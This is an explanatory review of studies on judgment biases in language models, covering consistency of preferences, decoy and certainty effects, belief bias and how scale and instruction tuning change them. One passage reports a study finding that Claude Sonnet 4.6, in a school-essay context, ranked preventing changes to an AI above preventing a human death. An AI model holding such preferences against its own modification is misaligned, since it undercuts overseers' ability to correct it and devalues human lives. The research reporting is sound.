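# Whether scale and instruction tuning make language models more or less humanlike in their judgment biases

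## Judgment biases, model training and the meanings of "humanlike"

A judgment bias is a systematic shift in judgments or choices caused by something that should not affect them, such as the wording of a question, an irrelevant number or an option nobody wants. Psychologists have documented these biases in experiments on people since the 1970s, and in the past few years researchers have begun running the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that people wrote, and most are then trained further on responses that raters liked, so they could easily pick up human biases. Developers also train them to answer correctly, which could remove those biases. Researchers disagree about whether the biases grow or fade as models get larger and receive more of this further training, and they use "humanlike" in more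 than one sense.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a classic example in 1979. In one question, a person has just received 1,000 and must choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, the person has just received 2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most people take the sure 500 in the first question and the gamble in the second. The final payoffs are identical:

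| Question | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 1,000, choose a gain | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000, even odds |
| Start with 2,000, choose a loss | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000, even odds |

Someone who cares only about the money they end up with can prefer either column, but must prefer the same one both times. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to explain how it tests models, and describes the same people answering both questions. In the 1979 experiment, a separate group answered each question, and the majority preference switched between the groups. This still shows that some individuals switch, because if more than half of a population prefers the sure gain and more than half prefers to gamble on the loss, some people must hold both preferences.

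Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explained the switch by proposing that people normally think of small outcomes as gains and losses from their current position, rather than as states of total wealth. In their account, prospect theory, each extra unit of gain or loss also counts for less than the one before. A gain of 1,000 then feels less than twice as good as a gain of 500, so people prefer a sure 500 to an even chance of 1,000. A loss of 1,000 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 500, so they prefer an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500.

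A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by wording the same facts differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, most respondents preferred a program that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When a second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, most chose the gamble.

Four other biases come up repeatedly in the work on language models.

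Anchoring is the pull of an estimate toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people were given a starting number from a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

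In the decoy effect, adding a third option makes one of the original two, the target, more popular. The third option, the decoy, is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the other original option. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that 44% of their business students chose the target car without a decoy and 66% chose it with one.

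The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which people tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but people catch the mistake more easily when nonsense words replace "diamonds" and "gems".

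Itzhak and colleagues treat the option with the higher expected value as rational, so they would favor an 80% chance of $4,000 (expected value $3,200) over a sure $3,000. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows people to dislike risk, as long as they consistently weight the worth of each outcome to them by its probability. Preferring the sure $3,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), where u is the worth of the money and u(0) is zero. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. The certainty effect violates the theory because people choose the sure $3,000 but also the 20% chance of $4,000, although either choice alone is consistent with it.

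Expected utility theory and the rules of logic are normative accounts of how one should choose or judge, while prospect theory is a descriptive account of how people do choose. The biases also differ in whether a single answer can be wrong. There is a correct answer to whether a syllogism is valid or what share of United Nations members are African, but not to which phone or gamble to pick. Training can therefore reward a model for the right answer to a syllogism, but for a choice between phones it can only reward an answer that somebody liked.

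### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Itzhak and colleagues gave base models choice problems in early trials, the models tended to produce more questions, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers.

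Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it usually has several stages. Instruction tuning, which developers often call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give responses that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate scoring model to the raters' comparisons and train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reasoning training teaches the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, typically by rewarding correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

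*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the size of each later stage for the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The "Think" model was trained on about 2.3 million worked reasoning examples written by two other models, then on about 200,000 preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The "Instruct" model, meant for ordinary conversation, started from the Think model as it was after the first of these stages. It was then trained on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning removed, followed by about 260,000 preference pairs and the same kind of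 reinforcement learning.

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a middle training phase of 100 billion tokens, before the base model was finished. Comparing that base model with its assistant therefore misses any effect of the early instruction data. A GPT model, rather than a person, judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct version. According to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), developers curate instruction and preference data for helpful, polished and structured responses that raters prefer, a much narrower range of text than the web.

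To see which training stage changes a bias, researchers need a saved copy of the model from after each one. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 because their developers released such copies. The order of stages differs among the three, with reinforcement learning coming before DPO in Apertus and after it in the OLMo models. OpenAI never released the base model behind GPT-4, so outside researchers cannot compare the model before and after these stages. The effect of scale, meaning the number of parameters, is hard to isolate because larger models usually also get more training data and computation.

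### Scoring a bias

Itzhak and colleagues measure bias by writing two sets of prompts that differ only in the biasing element. The treatment prompts contain it and the control prompts do not. One answer is the target, the one that a person with the bias would give more often in the treatment prompts. The bias score is a difference between two shares:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\text{target answers in treatment}}{\text{treatment prompts}} - \frac{\text{target answers in control}}{\text{control prompts}}$$

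If a model chooses the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts, its score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1. A positive score means a humanlike bias, in the same direction as people's, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

Applying the same subtraction to the students' choices of car in the decoy experiment gives 0.66 − 0.44 = 0.22. That figure compares different groups of students. When Huber and colleagues instead had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share across all six product types was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. They attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier choices. A language model that receives every prompt in a fresh conversation has no earlier choice to repeat, so the comparison between groups is closer to how the model is tested.

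A score of zero is hard to interpret, because a model that reasons perfectly and a model that answers at random both get zero. A model that already picks the target in every control prompt also cannot score above zero, however strongly the biasing element would otherwise affect it.

### Three questions about a model's answers

Internal consistency is the extent to which a model's answers agree with one another, and measuring it requires no comparison with people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, test it by making a model choose between two possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeat each comparison with the order swapped and pool the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They then check whether the preferences are complete, meaning that for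 any two outcomes the model prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. A violation of transitivity shows up as a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle one time in four, so a rate well below 25% is a sign of some order in the preferences. That order need not be sensible, since a model that always preferred the outcome with the shorter description would also produce almost no cycles.

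The bias score measures whether a model's answers err in the direction in which people err. Bini and colleagues approach this question by sorting each answer as rational, humanlike (meaning the irrational answer that most people give) or neither. In the paired gambles, a model that takes the sure option twice, or the gamble twice, is consistent about final payoffs and counts as rational. A model that takes the sure gain and then gambles on the loss counts as humanlike. One that gambles on the gain and then accepts the sure loss reverses the human mistake and counts as neither.

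Do the model's probabilities predict what people choose? This is fit to human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, give a model the transcript of a psychology experiment and record the probability it assigns to each answer the participant gave. Their measure is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

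Here N is the number of human answers and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to answer i. A lower score means a better fit, and the score rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to an answer that a person chose. The measure covers all human answers, including correct ones. If most people get a question right, a model that expects the right answer fits them well, though Bini and colleagues would classify that answer as rational, not humanlike.

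An invented example shows how much the answers to the three questions can differ. Suppose that 70% of people choose the sure gain in the first problem and 70% choose the gamble in the second. Four imaginary models answer both problems. For the bias score, the sure option is the target, the gain wording is the treatment and the loss wording is the control.

| Imaginary model | Same final payoffs chosen in both questions | Bias score | Average NLL (lower is better) |
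|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure option both times, with 99% probability | 98% | 0.00 | 2.31 |
| Takes the human majority's option each time, with 99% probability | 2% | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Splits 70 to 30, as people do | 42% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The first model is nearly rational, and it is the worst of the four at predicting people. The second has the human bias in an extreme form, yet a coin predicts people better, because the model assigns only a 1% probability to an answer that 30% of people give. The third predicts people best but is less consistent than the coin. "Consistent" is also ambiguous, because the second model would almost always repeat its answer to an identically worded question and becomes inconsistent only when the wording changes.

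Researchers disagree about how scale and post-training affect models' judgments and preferences, and their experiments conflict. Mazeika and colleagues argue that as models grow, their preferences become orderly enough to count as values. Itzhak and colleagues worry that tuning on instructions and human feedback introduces human biases or strengthens existing ones. Binz and colleagues argue nearly the reverse, that post-training makes models behave less like people because it aims at useful and correct answers, and people's answers are often neither. Bini and colleagues think the effect depends on the kind of question, with larger and newer models answering more like people on questions of preference and more correctly on questions of belief.

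## The case that larger models have more consistent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of things that could happen, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a language model pairs of descriptions, with each pair in both orders, and it had to pick one by replying with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the model answered each prompt ten times. The researchers pooled the answers from both orders to calculate how often the model chose each outcome over the other.

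Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is a lot to ask about repeatedly. The researchers started with a random set of pairs and roughly estimated how much the model valued each outcome. They then asked mostly about pairs with similar estimated values and outcomes they had compared least often.

To turn the choices into values, they fitted a random-utility model, which treats the worth of an outcome (its utility) as a number that varies somewhat each time someone asks. Their version is called Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the number for each outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², independently of the other outcomes. The probability of choosing x over y is then

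$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79% of the time. If both variances were 0.1, the same difference in means would give about 96%.

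The researchers fitted means and variances to a model's choices, then used them to predict its choices on pairs they had left out. If the choices don't reflect a common ranking, no set of means will predict those pairs well.

### What changes with scale

The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion, and also included closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On most of the graphs, "scale" is a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rather than its number of parameters.

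Models with higher MMLU scores were more decisive, meaning they chose the same outcome more reliably across repeated questions and different option orders. They also produced fewer preference cycles, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle fell below 1%.

These two results overlap. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, and picks the higher-ranked outcome of any pair 70% of the time. If we draw one answer for each of the three pairs, we get a cycle 21% of the time. At 95%, the cycle rate falls to about 5%, and at 99% to about 1%, although the ranking is the same. But decisiveness can't produce a low rate by itself, because a model with a fixed but arbitrary winner for every pair would still have cycles about as often as a model that picked each winner by coin toss.

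The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit more accurately for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities obeyed expected utility theory. For example, if the fit gives $100 a utility of 1.2 and winning nothing a utility of −0.4, a lottery with a 50% chance of each should have a utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4. They estimated each lottery's utility separately, from the model's choices between it and other outcomes, and measured the gap between the two figures. The average gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU accuracy.

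The gap also shrank when the probabilities were not stated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each one is to win. The fitting procedure doesn't force these figures to agree, because it estimates the utilities of basic outcomes from choices that involve no lotteries. Still, the average gap can be small even if a model violates this rule in particular cases, such as by giving extra weight to a sure thing.

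Three further tests gave similar results. In 20 small scenarios, the values that more capable models assigned to intermediate states more closely matched those states' chances of leading to a good result. The match was much worse when the researchers made the chances unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the odds of a promotion. Simple statistical predictors could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations, and were more accurate for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

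Any one of these results could have a trivial explanation, such as a rule of always preferring the shorter description, but that rule wouldn't explain why the value of a lottery matches the values of its prizes. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabeled the options or placed the questions inside software engineering logs. The best argument for taking the preferences seriously is that it's hard to think of a shallow rule that would pass all of these tests.

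The argument about scale is weaker, because a model with a high MMLU score usually has more parameters but also tends to be newer and to have had better data and post-training. MMLU questions are multiple choice and answered with a letter, so a model that handles that format badly will look both less capable and less consistent. The models listed for most of the experiments are all chat models, so the trend can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

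Order effects can reflect either indifference or bias. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. The researchers concluded that the model always picks A when it is indifferent but has to choose, and pooling both orders did make the utilities fit better across many models. However, a tendency to favor the letter A that only affects close choices would produce the same answers, and in a person we'd call that a judgment bias. Pooling the orders hides it from the consistency scores, though the researchers report that order effects become rare in larger models.

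### Improving an outcome step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. Coherent values should carry over to new cases. If a model prefers a small apartment to a car, and a large apartment is better than a small one, the model should also prefer the large apartment to the car.

They took outcomes from the 2025 set that could plausibly be better or worse by degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders by comparing the steps in pairs, judging whether each step changed only the intended property, and putting all seven steps in order. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that survived all three checks. The check on the intended property was lenient, since only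 9 ladders clearly passed it and it did not exclude the 115 with inconclusive results.

Each step then went up against the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pairing, with the order swapped for half of the trials. A ladder and one comparison outcome give a curve of seven win rates, so each model produces 3,000 curves. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next. A score of 58.2% therefore doesn't mean that 58.2% of a model's choices were coherent. These invented curves show what passes:

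| Behavior against one comparison outcome | Win rates from worst step to best | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 | Yes |
| One small dip | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 | No |
| Always answers "A" | 0.50 at every step | Yes |
| Always picks the comparison outcome | 0.00 at every step | Yes |

A model can fail because of a single changed answer out of 20, and it can pass without responding to the ladder at all. To deal with this, Ajayi and colleagues also report how many curves have a statistically significant upward trend. And they asked each model to compare the steps of a ladder directly with one another. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 give the clearest comparison:

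| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning | Curves that never dip | Curves with a significant rise | Ladders with every direct comparison right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 24 of 100 |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 56 of 100 |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 70 of 100 |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 64 of 100 |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 79 of 100 |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 85 of 100 |

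On the main score, Nano with reasoning (58.2%) beats Mini (54.1%) and the standard model (41.3%) without reasoning. Mini beats the standard model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't grow with capability and that reasoning matters more than size. They suggest that Mini's lead may come from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, but they didn't test this.

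The last column of the table supports the opposite view. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, the larger versions did better both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the number of perfectly ordered ladders rose with model size from 24 to 56 to 70. GPT-5.5 helped choose the ladders, which may favor models from the same company, but that wouldn't explain why the larger ones did better. So in this family, size improves how well a model recognizes which outcome is better, but doesn't reliably make it apply that ranking more consistently when the alternative is something unrelated.

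The inconsistency looks real. GPT-5.4 with reasoning got 99.4% of the direct comparisons right, yet more than 40% of its curves dipped somewhere. Some of those dips will be due to noise or to steps that are nearly equal in value, and the researchers concede that a few neighboring steps may be hard to tell apart. But these explanations are unlikely to account for all the dips, because the model almost never confuses the steps when it compares them directly.

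Turning on reasoning raised the main score in five of the six models tested both ways. The exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. But the share of curves with a significant rise fell in all six, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves, in which the comparison outcome wins or loses at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning was the most extreme case, with the highest main score (80.1%) and the lowest share of rising curves (58.0%). A flat curve can be reasonable, since no improvement to a minor convenience should make it preferable to a cure for a disease, but it gives the model no chance to fail.

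In one comparison that bears on post-training, the base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% and the hybrid version with reasoning off scored 79.5%. Some or all of this gap may come from the scoring, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to the two letters and the other models from the answers they wrote. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so the base model may have failed on tiny dips that would disappear in a count of 20 answers. Two of their descriptions of the base model are also hard to reconcile. They write in an appendix that its curves trend strongly in the wrong direction, but their results table shows a significant rise in 87.4% of them.

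### Other replies to the 2025 study

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model by current standards. This confirms the finding that one ranking can account for most of a model's choices. It also suggests that by 2026 even fairly small models were close to the maximum score on this test, which leaves little room for an effect of scale.

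They then checked whether the rankings carried over to other behavior. They asked the models to translate text and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund. Work done for an outcome the writer ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced a win rate of 76.8%, so they could write better and the judges could notice. This tests a different kind of consistency from the museum-fire test, where the model was still stating a preference, only in its own words.

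A model can also rank items consistently but value them inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests models' estimates of what a person would be willing to pay for things. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the $20 item for the $30 one. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict the 2025 results, but they do show that a model can be inconsistent when it has to give amounts instead of choosing between options.

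Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the forced choices but changed the task around them. Five models chose among 50 outcomes, both in a neutral version and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

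The sizes of the preferences also changed with context. Mazeika and colleagues had used their utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o. Trhlik and colleagues found that for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the neutral version.

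Some of this may not be inconsistency. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits a Reddit post, and the researchers say they can't separate a change in preference from a change in the model's estimate of what the user wants. But earlier studies used the neutral version, which often differed from the other versions more than they differed from each other, so an exchange rate measured with the neutral version may not hold in other contexts.

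Trhlik and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest share of significant rank changes (33%) and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest (12%). The average size of the changes doesn't support this, since outcomes moved by 2.7 places in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.5 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 2.6 in Claude. The small model's answers were probably noisier, so fewer of its changes reached significance even though they were as large as Claude's.

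Evidence from actual choices is more limited. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Yamin et al., 2026) compared models' stated preferences with their choices and found only moderate coherence.

### Systematic and random errors

A model can also be inconsistent by giving different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by sampling at least 30 answers per question in most of their experiments and splitting the error into two parts:

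$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias here is the systematic part of the error, such as settling on the same wrong option every time. This is broader than a judgment bias because it needs no identifiable cause. Variance is the part that comes from varying answers. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

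The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and estimated each question's difficulty from the length of the largest model's reasoning. On easy questions, the share of error that was random fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

The random share of error can rise even as a model's answers become less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so a quarter of its error is random. A larger model has 0.05 of each, so half of its error is random, but its variance is half the small model's. The larger models in the study made fewer errors overall, and the results on hard questions suggest that size reduced systematic errors faster than random ones. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure, bias also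 fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

Hägele and colleagues found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly less random, in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The ladder study turned reasoning on or off, which is closer to changing the budget than to comparing longer and shorter attempts. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer, which seems at first to conflict with the ladder study. Even on a single question, longer-than-usual attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but more scattered in their mistakes. An unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model is struggling.

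The two studies also measured different kinds of inconsistency. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they sample words, to zero. Their models usually gave nearly the same answer on repeated trials, so many of the dips probably came from how a model responded to particular wordings and would have recurred if the researchers had asked again. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where a correct or intended answer existed, so their findings don't show whether preferences between a kayak and a horse become steadier as models get larger.

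### Consistency and likeness to people

None of these experiments gave people the same forced choices or ladders, so the models' rates of cycles and dips can't be compared with human rates. A model with a cycle rate below 1% might be more consistent than a typical person, or about as consistent.

A model could also pass every transitivity test and still show a strong framing effect. The Thurstonian fit assigns a utility to each description, so two descriptions of one event count as two outcomes. If 600 people are at risk, "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" describe the same result, but a model could rank the first well above the second without creating any cycles. Mazeika and colleagues varied what they called framing by changing the question from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?", and left the outcomes as they were. Only a direct test can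 show how often models of different sizes exhibit framing effects.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities converged as the models became more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites work by Huang and colleagues in which different models stated nearly identical values and agreed with one another far more than people do. People who each had consistent preferences would still disagree with one another.

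In one of the 2025 experiments, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount up to five years later, then estimated how steeply each model discounted the future. They left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Among the rest, the curves of more capable models were closer to hyperbolic discounting, a form of inconsistency common in people, and further from exponential discounting.

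Under hyperbolic discounting, an amount A after n months is worth A / (1 + kn) today, where k sets how impatient someone is. With k = 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so $1,000 now is better. If both payments come two years later, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,500 is worth $375, so waiting is better. Someone with this curve plans to wait for the larger sum but, after two years, takes the $1,000. Exponential discounting never causes that reversal, because adding the same delay to both payments shrinks their values in the same proportion. The researchers always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they didn't observe models reversing themselves, but the curves they fitted to the more capable models imply that those models would.

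## The case that instruction and preference training add human biases

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, whereas the consistency experiments mostly compared finished chat models with one another. They tested the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias, and found that tuning usually raised the bias scores. They did not test framing or anchoring, so the paper provides no evidence about either effect.

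### Three tests before and after tuning

For the decoy effect, the researchers listed products with a price and a quality rating and asked the model to choose one. In one control prompt, the options are a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The treatment prompt adds a $438 phone, which costs more than the $350 phone but has the same rating. A model with the human bias would pick the $350 phone more often when the $438 phone is on the list.

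They did this for frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, using four wordings, realistic prices and every possible order of the options, which produced 432 control prompts and 5,184 treatment prompts. The target was sometimes the cheaper of the two original products and sometimes the more expensive, and the paper reports a separate score for each case.

The certainty test used pairs of choices like the earlier one between $3,000 and $4,000, with prizes from $2,400 to $5,000. The target was the smaller prize, which was guaranteed in the treatment prompts but not in the control prompts.

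For belief bias, the model judged whether arguments were valid. Half of the arguments were about real things and half contained invented words, as in "All zint are thade". The target is the correct answer. The belief-valid score is the model's accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions, minus its accuracy on valid arguments with invented words. The belief-invalid score is its accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, minus its accuracy on invalid arguments with invented words. In both cases, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable gives the correct answer, so a positive score means that believability helped the model. By these definitions, the scores leave out arguments in which belief and logic conflict, such as the invalid one about transparent diamonds.

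The researchers tested three families of models. They treated OpenAI's DaVinci-002 as an instruction-tuned version of the GPT-3 base model DaVinci, and DaVinci-003 as a version also trained with RLHF. The other two families were T5 and Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, and Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, with 7 billion.

| Model | Training | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief-valid | Belief-invalid |
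|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
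| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Excluding DaVinci-003, instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions in 14 of the table's 15 comparisons, and 10 of those 14 differences were statistically significant. The gap was clearest on the two belief scores, where every base model scored between −0.03 and 0.05 and every tuned model between 0.19 and 0.65. The certainty score also rose in all three families, although the rise from T5 to Flan-T5 could be due to chance.

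The decoy scores fit the argument badly. Five of the eight scores for tuned models are negative. The two highest, 0.20 for Flan-T5 and 0.24 for Mistral-Instruct, are close to the 0.22 that the same subtraction gives for the students choosing cars in Huber and colleagues' study. But Flan-T5 showed the effect only when the target was the cheaper product, and Mistral-Instruct only when it was the more expensive one.

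Flan-T5 scored −0.18 because it chose the more expensive product in nearly every control prompt, which left almost no room for a positive score, and because it sometimes chose the decoy when the decoy cost even more. Choosing the decoy is neither rational nor a familiar human bias.

Model size had no consistent effect on bias scores. Itzhak and colleagues compared the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 (XXL) with a 3-billion-parameter version (XL). The larger model scored higher on certainty, belief-valid and the decoy with a cheaper target, but lower on belief-invalid and the decoy with an expensive target. They give conflicting explanations for the lower belief-invalid score, attributing it to better accuracy on nonsense arguments in one caption but to worse accuracy in another caption and the main text. By the paper's definition, worse accuracy on nonsense arguments would raise the score, other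 things being equal.

GPT-4 didn't follow a single pattern either. It sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers put one example question and answer in each prompt and tested DaVinci-003 the same way:

| Model, with one example | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief-valid | Belief-invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci-003 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
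| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on mathematics problems, and Itzhak and colleagues suggest this may have reduced its belief bias. That seems plausible, since syllogisms have right answers that training can reward. But GPT-4 differed from DaVinci-003 in many other ways, and the researchers say they can't attribute the change to any one of them.

### Whether the base models were unbiased

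The argument that tuning adds biases depends on the base models' low scores, and a base model can score low without judging well. DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. In the certainty test there are always two options, and the researchers used every order, so a model that always picks the last option picks the target half of the time in both conditions. Its score is zero, which is what DaVinci got. In the decoy test there are two options in the control prompts and three in the treatment prompts, so the same model would score

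$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{2} \approx -0.17$$

DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. Its scores on both tests are about what you'd get from a model that ignored the options.

A model that chose at random would score about −0.17 on the decoy test, and a model that never chose the decoy and was not influenced by it would score zero, so only a score clearly above zero is evidence of the human bias. A rise from −0.17 toward zero could mean that tuning taught a model to read the options. This may be what happened when the score for expensive targets rose from −0.15 in DaVinci to −0.02 in DaVinci-003.

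The belief test has a similar problem. A model that called every argument valid would get all the valid arguments right and all the invalid ones wrong, whatever words they contained, so it would score zero on both measures. Among the three GPT-3 models, accuracy on the logic task and bias scores rose together. Itzhak and colleagues present this as a warning that more accurate models can be more biased, but we would also expect this pattern if DaVinci was too bad at the task to show a bias. A base model that scores zero may still have learned a lot about human judgment, since Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people's choices better than tuned ones do.

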